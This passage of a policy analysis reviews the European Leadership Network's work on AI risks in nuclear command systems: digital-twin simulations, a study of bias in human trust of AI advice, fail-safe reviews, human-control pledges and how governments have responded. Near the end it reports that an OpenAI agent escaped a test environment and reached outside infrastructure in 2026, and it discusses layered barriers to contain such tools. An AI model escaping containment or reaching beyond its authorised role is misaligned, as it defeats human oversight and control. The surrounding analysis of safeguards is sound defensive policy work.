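The checklist also has no question about the total time the checks would take. Suppose it takes four minutes to inspect the data feed, five to examine the video and three to reach the enemy capital. Each check fits within ten minutes, but a small team doing them one after another would need twelve. The project set out to find this kind of combined risk. One question, about the scenarios used in training exercises, might reveal it, but only if someone put all three events in one scenario. Most of the other questions treat EDTs as a single category, so a state could answer them one technology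 at a time and never consider a combination.

### Simulating a crisis with a digital twin

Simulation is better suited to finding this kind of problem. A digital twin is a virtual model that updates as the real system changes, an idea engineers developed for manufacturing. In their April 2025 brief, Pogrebna and colleagues proposed that nuclear-weapon states build twins of their own decision-making and NC3. Officials could use them to test defences against a cyber attack or see whether a GSA measure changes the course of a crisis. They could also replay a past event, such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983, with one detail altered.

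The ELN and the AI and Cyber Futures Institute, an Australian research centre, tested an early prototype with experts between October 2024 and February 2025. The prototype covered three of the six technologies: cyber operations, AI and deepfakes. The brief describes the results as encouraging but gives no participant numbers or measured outcomes. It shows that such a tool can be built but doesn't establish that the tool reduces risk.

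A more basic difficulty is the lack of data. Pogrebna and colleagues argued that ordinary risk analysis struggles with nuclear crises because there have been so few. A twin has the same problem, since nobody can check a model of nuclear escalation against many real cases, the way engineers can check a model of a jet engine against the engine. Its forecasts would largely reflect its designers' existing beliefs about how leaders behave. A twin could still reveal practical faults, such as the twelve minutes of checks in the example above, because those depend on procedures that a state can time.

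Security is another obstacle, because a useful twin would contain some of a state's most sensitive secrets. The brief suggests running the twin offline to protect them, but it would then lose the live data that, by the brief's own definition, distinguishes a twin from an ordinary simulation. Pogrebna and colleagues also recognise that a government could misuse a twin to plan a nuclear war, or could feed it biased assumptions and cite the results to justify striking first.

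### How human and machine biases interact

In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Pogrebna and Paul (2026) used a prototype twin to study how people respond to AI advice in a crisis. Participants came from a network of younger leaders and included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Each group played the same crisis three times. In the first round they had only ordinary intelligence and diplomacy. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added automated warnings, derived from the GSA Framework, at points where bias might affect a decision. The warnings did not recommend what to do.

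Participants identified seven biases as especially relevant. Three are overconfidence, an illusion of control, and a tendency to plan for the worst case. People also tend to assume that an opponent is acting in bad faith, and to see the opponent's preparations as aggressive but their own as defensive. The last two biases are misreading ambiguous evidence and deferring to the group or to senior figures.

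The main finding about AI was that people tended to accept its output when it matched their expectations and set it aside when it did not. One participant remarked, "It confirmed what we were already thinking."

A simple calculation shows how much damage this habit could do. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an attack is under way, then receives five independent reports from a system that is right 80 per cent of the time. Four indicate no attack and one indicates an attack. An officer who weighed all five correctly would lower the estimate to about 2 per cent. One who counted only the report that agreed with the initial suspicion would raise it to about 86 per cent. If no attack is under way, the system was right in four of its five reports, matching its stated accuracy, but the second officer has become more confident in a false belief.

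Group behaviour could make this worse. Participants noticed that people tended to defer to whoever spoke with confidence, and found it hard to reopen a question once the group had settled it. A confident official with a favourable AI estimate would be difficult to challenge. But Pogrebna and Paul also reported that AI could reduce bias by exposing hidden assumptions or suggesting alternatives, so they called it a "bias modulator".

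The report does not give the number of participants or describe how decisions differed between rounds, so it provides no evidence that the GSA warnings worked. Such results would be hard to interpret anyway, because every group played the rounds in the same order. By the third round, participants already knew the crisis, so any improvement might have come from practice. Giving different groups different orders would have helped to separate the effect of practice from that of the warnings.

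The organisers also asked participants to look for bias, and much of the evidence is what participants thought real leaders would do. Selective trust is still a plausible finding, since it also appeared in the ELN's 2023 exercises. But neither workshop measured how strong it would be among experienced officials in a real emergency.

### The strengths and limits of a private checklist

The GSA Framework avoids the verification problem that weakens Saltini's moratorium. A state that finds and repairs a weak point in its own warning system is safer whether or not its rivals do the same. It can also be more candid in a secret review than in one it expects to publish. The lack of a treaty is therefore an advantage for guardrails on testing, training and backup.

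It is less of an advantage for measures that protect another state. A promise not to attack an adversary's NC3 is reassuring only if the adversary believes it. Many military satellites carry both nuclear and conventional communications, so a government could break the promise while aiming only at conventional forces. The framework makes its six pledges public, but outsiders cannot see whether a state is preparing to break one.

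Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the framework. The 2024 report and the two later papers name no state that has used it, and the only trial they describe is the third round of the ELN's own simulation. Governments may have used it privately, since a defence ministry could work through every question without telling anyone. A government that has done this could say so and list the topics it covered while keeping its answers secret.

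## What does the ELN's work ask of governments, and has anyone acted on it?

Since 2023, the ELN and its partners have repeatedly asked every nuclear-armed state to carry out a fail-safe review, which looks for ways in which an accident, an error or an intruder could lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. A government could meet this request by conducting the review in secret and announcing only that it had done so. Other ELN authors want more, including a working definition of human control and an end to nuclear threats against cyber attackers. Governments have publicly agreed with some of these ideas, but there is little evidence that the ELN persuaded them.

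### Who asks for what

The call for fail-safe reviews comes from the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (EASLG), a forum of current and former officials and experts. An early EASLG statement lists the ELN as one of four organisations behind it, with NTI, the Munich Security Conference and the Russian International Affairs Council. The group made the call at Munich in February 2023. Two years later, the EASLG (2025) repeated it, citing cyber threats and AI, and asked the P5 to publish commitments before the 2026 NPT Review Conference.

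The ELN itself signed the next version, the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), alongside NTI, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network and China's Grandview Institution. The signatories warned that AI in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making could make nuclear use more likely. They suggested that the P5 consider a joint statement supporting fail-safe at the conference, and stressed that a review needs no negotiation, treaty or verification. This makes the request easy to accept, but also easy to satisfy with little effort. A government could announce a review that never examined AI, and outsiders would not know.

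In the 2025 brief, Saltini instead asked the European Union to lead discussion of AI and nuclear weapons at REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), a series of intergovernmental summits that began in 2023. She also wanted the EU to bring AI into NPT diplomacy and to commission research on high-risk uses. The EU has no nuclear weapons of its own, and France is its only nuclear-armed member, so it cannot change how most nuclear weapons systems work, but it can put a subject on an agenda and pay for research.

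More recently, in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), policy fellow Nikita Gryazin proposed that the P5 develop a common agenda covering human control, communication about AI incidents and the treatment of AI-generated assessments in warning systems.

### Nuclear threats against new technologies

Since 2022 the ELN has also run a project that opposes using nuclear threats to deter attacks with new technology. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the American nuclear review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Britain has since adopted similar language. On its page *Responding to new technological threats without nuclear weapons*, the ELN argues that no government has clearly defined which attacks would be comparable to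 a nuclear one, and that this ambiguity makes nuclear use more likely.

Julia Berghofer, a senior policy fellow, proposed that Britain and other nuclear states become more resilient instead. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. An attacker who expects to achieve nothing has little reason to try. Other contributors argued that a nuclear reply to a cyber attack would probably be disproportionate under international law, and that the victim may not know who carried out the attack. A government could therefore retaliate against the wrong country.

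Eva-Nour Repussard of BASIC, a British disarmament institute, observed that cyber attacks on Britain had surged over the past decade despite the threat. But the threat is meant to prevent an attack that cripples the country, and nobody expected it to stop spying or ransomware, so the surge doesn't show that it failed. The absence of a crippling attack doesn't show that it worked either. Defenders of the policy could also reply that if the threshold were precise, an attacker would know exactly how much damage is safe to inflict.

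Berghofer's first paper for the project criticised American policy a month after the ELN published the P5 study that the State Department had funded. This is some evidence that American money did not stop ELN staff from criticising the United States, although the two projects were separate.

### How much does a human have to control?

Four of the P5 have pledged human control in some form, but Russia has not taken a clear official position. The commander of its land-based nuclear missiles said in December 2024 that replacing humans in decisions to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which leaves open what Russia might do later.

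The pledges also differ in what they cover. Their wording appears in the report by Su and colleagues, on the Arms Control Association project page and in the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

| Who made the pledge | What people must do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Stay "in the loop" | Actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision |
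| France and Britain | Keep control and stay involved | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision |
| US Congress, 2024 | Take positive action | Executing a president's decision |
| United States and China, November 2024 | Keep control | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

Because the first two pledges include the word "informing", they require people to take part in assessing whether an attack is under way, at least where that work is critical. Under the American-Chinese wording, software could do all of that work as long as a person made the final choice. Militaries already use AI at this earlier stage. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), executive director Daryl Kimball quoted the commander of American nuclear forces, who said in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped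 it interpret vast streams of data. Kimball warned that the resulting speed could weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of the final decision.

Gryazin's definition, the most practical in the ELN's recent work, requires that decision-makers know when AI has produced an assessment, can challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. An officer who approves a machine's advice unread would not meet these conditions, nor would a leader who has no time to question it.

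They would not catch information that the AI leaves out. Suppose a warning centre receives 10,000 reports in an hour, and an AI selects the 20 that seem most important. An officer who knows this can question all 20, but if a report of a faulty radar is among the other 9,980, the officer has no reason to ask for it. A second team working from the unfiltered reports might find it, which is a form of the redundancy that Saltini recommended, but the search would take time the leader may not have.

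Gryazin therefore focused on decision time. One of his proposals is de-alerting, which means keeping weapons in a state where they take longer to launch. This helps whether a false warning comes from an AI model, a broken sensor or a person. The usual objections are that these weapons may be easier to destroy in a surprise attack, and that rushing to make them ready again in a crisis could look like preparation for war.

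A rival also could not easily verify a pledge of human control. An inspector might watch an officer approve every step in an exercise, but the state could change the software or the procedure the next day. Su and colleagues report that some experts regard such commitments as "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and a system of governance come with them. In closed meetings, officials from states without nuclear weapons worried instead that insisting on human control might legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped the principle from a 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought these states' support.

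### Firebreaks and the search for specific measures

The Firebreaks project is based on the view that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but cannot prevent every kind of accident. The Arms Control Association and its two partners complain that existing recommendations are "tentative and scattershot". They plan to have specialists in AI policy and nuclear operations draft targeted measures, then use tabletop exercises and other feedback to judge whether the measures would work in the United States. Experts on other nuclear-armed states would then assess whether the measures could apply in those states.

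The ELN is to contribute mainly in this later phase, by finding European experts on nuclear powers other than the United States. The project also builds on an earlier ELN report that recommended fail-safe reviews and an appropriate level of human control. As of June 2026 the project's page listed no publications, so it is too early to judge whether the menu will be more specific than the advice the project criticises.

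After an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure in 2026, Gryazin argued for several layers of barriers to keep an AI tool away from data and functions outside its authorised role. His proposal gives an idea of what a firebreak could mean in practice. He acknowledged that the incident did not show that a language model could penetrate nuclear command. Engineers can test such barriers by trying to break through them, which is an advantage over a general pledge.

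### How the ELN tries to reach governments

The ELN's usual method is to involve people whom officials already know. The 2026 fail-safe statement drew on meetings with senior figures from nuclear-armed states in 2024 and 2025. Its signatories include a former head of India's nuclear forces, a former Pakistani army chief, a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president of the Grandview Institution. The access is impressive, but none of these signatories could commit a government. Four of the five co-conveners, including Browne, also hold senior posts at NTI, so the statement had fewer independent organisers than its long list of names suggests.

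Younger specialists give the ELN another route to influence. It publishes work by members of the Younger Generation Leaders Network, and Héloïse Fayet, who wrote the survey of French thinking on AI, signed the fail-safe statement as a member of that network. The ELN reports that Saltini presented her P5 research to NEVER, another of its networks, at a meeting where members working at NATO's science organisation and the Inter-Parliamentary Union also spoke. These contacts may matter more in ten years than they do now, so their influence is hard to measure.

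The ELN's most direct access to a government was in Germany. According to the ELN, Saltini and Oliver Meier, now its policy and research director, both wrote papers for the German Foreign Office's conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction in June 2024. The ministry also helps fund the ELN's technology project. Its officials clearly wanted to hear from ELN authors, but that is not evidence that they changed a policy in response.

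Contact with Russia has become far harder. On 25 March 2025, Russia's Prosecutor General's Office announced that the ELN had been declared "undesirable". It accused the ELN of promoting NATO expansion and an "anti-Russian agenda", and of using its younger leaders' network to gather information (Prosecutor General's Office of the Russian Federation, *NATO-funded European Leadership Network has been declared undesirable*, 2025).

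The designation bars the ELN from working in Russia and exposes Russians who work with it to punishment. According to the EU asylum agency's *Legislation on undesirable organisations and foreign agents*, a first offence brings a fine of 5,000 to 15,000 roubles (about €50 to €155). A repeat offence can bring up to four years in prison for taking part in a banned organisation's activities, and up to six for organising them. Quoting or linking to the organisation's publications can count as involvement.

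A researcher in Russia who wrote a study for the ELN now, as Oleg Shakirov did in 2023, would therefore risk a fine, and prosecution if they did it again. Attending a workshop would carry a similar risk. Track 2 depends on candour, and this law gives Russians a strong reason to stay away or to say only what their government would approve.

The 2026 statement asked the P5 to act together, but it had almost no Russian support. None of its co-conveners was Russian, and the only signatory listed under Russia appears as "Russia/Greece". Igor Ivanov, the former Russian foreign minister, had once helped to lead the EASLG. The designation may not explain this change, since the war in Ukraine had already damaged these relationships.

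### Should AI companies help to govern the risk?

ELN authors disagree about how far governments can rely on the companies that build AI. In the European Leadership Network's *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?* (2026), Meier argued that governments cannot rely on them. He was reacting to a speech that Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave at the Vatican on 25 May in response to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Olah acknowledged that money, ambition and geopolitics sometimes conflict with doing the right thing, and looked to people outside the companies to insist on it. Meier saw this as evading responsibility and noted that Olah did not address war. He concluded that governments and international organisations would have to impose rules.

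Meier conceded that Olah had only seven minutes, and one short speech is weak evidence about a whole industry. He also credited Anthropic with refusing a Pentagon demand to abandon its principles on human control in warfare, though he said the company had still supported the American war against Iran. The refusal shows that a company can sometimes impose a limit that a government does not want. It also partly supports Meier's conclusion, because a safeguard that depends on a company's willingness to refuse could disappear when its leaders or contracts change. Olah's appeal to outsiders is also close to an argument for regulation.

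The main reason to involve companies is their knowledge. Saltini's 2023 study included people from industry in its workshops, and regulators can hardly test a model without access to it. In the European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, Andrew Jones counted leading AI companies among those proposing safeguards, but found the proposals disconnected, poorly implemented and mostly voluntary. Gryazin suggested that governments make and enforce the rules, while developers provide transparency, access for testing, and systems that people can monitor and halt. This is compatible with Meier's main point, since a company can supply evidence without deciding what is safe enough.

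### What should follow the Rome Declaration

Gryazin was responding to a declaration that more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed in Rome on 16 July 2026, according to Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*. Its supporters want fail-safe reviews, longer decision times and a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. Gryazin took the treaty seriously but expected it to take years, and proposed adapting existing tools in the meantime.

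Governments could test their hotlines regularly, add AI incidents to the procedures for using them, and give notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. He suggested modelling voluntary exchanges about AI on the Vienna Document, a European agreement under which states exchange military information and announce major exercises. States would also repeat their fail-safe reviews as the technology changed, since a review from 2024 could not have covered a model released in 2026.

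These measures are modest enough to begin without a treaty, but most still need a willing partner. A hotline is useless if the other side does not answer or does not believe what it hears. National fail-safe reviews are the main exception, so they are a sensible place to start when governments are barely talking.

### What governments have done

The United States had completed its own fail-safe review by February 2025, according to the EASLG's statement that month. This is the government action that most closely matches a request. The group had called for such reviews two years earlier, but it did not say that its call prompted this one or that the review covered AI.

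The joint P5 statement is a clearer failure. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes four weeks of negotiation that ended on 22 May without an agreed document, and it mentions no P5 statement on fail-safe. The United States, Britain and France did issue a joint call for talks on strategic stability and concrete steps to reduce risk, but all five P5 states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. InDepthNews (2026) reports that language on AI in nuclear command was also removed after Russia alone opposed it. If that account is right, Russia blocked what would have been a small success for Saltini's hope of bringing AI into the NPT.

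European governments were active at the February 2026 REAIM summit, but its outcome document (REAIM, 2026) does not mention nuclear weapons. Spain hosted the summit, and 22 of the EU's 27 members are among the 45 states listed in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The outcome document does recommend crisis communications, training, and AI that supports human judgement without replacing it, all of which ELN authors would welcome. Support was also narrower than before. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, reported that more than 60 countries had endorsed the 2024 document, and that neither the United States nor China endorsed the new one.

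The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025, when it demanded human control and oversight of NC3 and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ruling out AI systems that initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. China must have abstained, because it was not among the nine opponents and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) found that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

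Britain and France thus opposed a text that cited their own policy of human control, possibly because the nuclear resolution covers whole command systems, while their pledge covers only critical actions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States objected to "a global governance regime", but that objection concerned a companion resolution on military AI in general. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control.

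After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This latest understanding between the United States and China is broader than their 2024 statement because it would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but it is weaker because an officer can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

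The ELN's P5 study, published in November 2023, could not have influenced the American, British and French wording on human control, which dates from 2022 at the latest. The 2024 statement came a year after the study, which the State Department had funded, so American negotiators could have known its findings about China. But their own government had already made a stronger pledge. Only China made a new commitment in the statement, and there is no sign that the study influenced Chinese officials.

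Other researchers have noticed the ELN's work. Su and colleagues cited both Saltini's study and the Livermore analysis of nuclear decision-making, and the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* quoted Gryazin. However, the German Foreign Office funds both SIPRI's project and the ELN's, and the Arms Control Association is the ELN's partner in Firebreaks. A government document that adopted something distinctive to the ELN's work, such as the GSA questions or Saltini's impact categories, would be stronger evidence of its influence than a general pledge of human control, which could have come from many sources.
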